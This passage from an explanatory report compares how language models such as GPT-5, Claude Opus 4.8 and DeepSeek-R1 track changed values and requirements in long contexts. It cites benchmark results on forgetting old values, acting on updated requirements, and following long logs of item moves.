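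The table does not show whether written reasoning made the difference, because the newer models, which all used it, also differ from GPT-4o in size and training. In Wang and Sun's tests, reasoning did not help in three of four pairs of models, and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason first. The reasoning models in those tests often ran out of room for their answers at around 100 updates per key or fewer. Guo and colleagues found that a sentence of reasoning helped Qwen2.5-7B with only 2 to 8 old values, but it made almost no difference to GPT-4o with 256.

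GPT-5's perfect score also seems to conflict with its middling result in Chattaraj and Raj's study, but the tasks differ in size. Guo and colleagues asked for one value after 384 exchanges, while Chattaraj and Raj used up to 13,800 pairs and tested 46 keys. Llama 4 Maverick went from nearly perfect to nearly zero when it had to report more keys, so GPT-5 could plausibly do well on one task and poorly on the other.

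Newer models also coped when they had to act on changed information. In 24 scenarios, a model had to book a venue or schedule a session after many of the requirements had changed or lapsed. With the full history in the prompt, GPT-5 chose the best option in 92 of 96 cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 95, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 92 and Claude Sonnet 5 in 88. The other responses were invalid or incomplete, and none made a choice based on old requirements.

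Large language models still make many errors on much harder histories. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that move items among 16 slots, then asked what was in a given slot at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, with nine of its responses cut off at the length limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the prompt gave the final state directly.

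These logs test long calculation as well as forgetting, because each move depends on the results of earlier ones and one mistake can spoil the answer. A model that got 99.93% of the operations right would complete all 2,048 without a mistake only about 24% of the time. In a smaller variant, operations took effect only after a later line confirmed them. Claude Opus 4.8 got 12 of 17 questions right in that variant and 16 of 17 when the log showed each effect at the point where it happened, a difference that could be due to chance.
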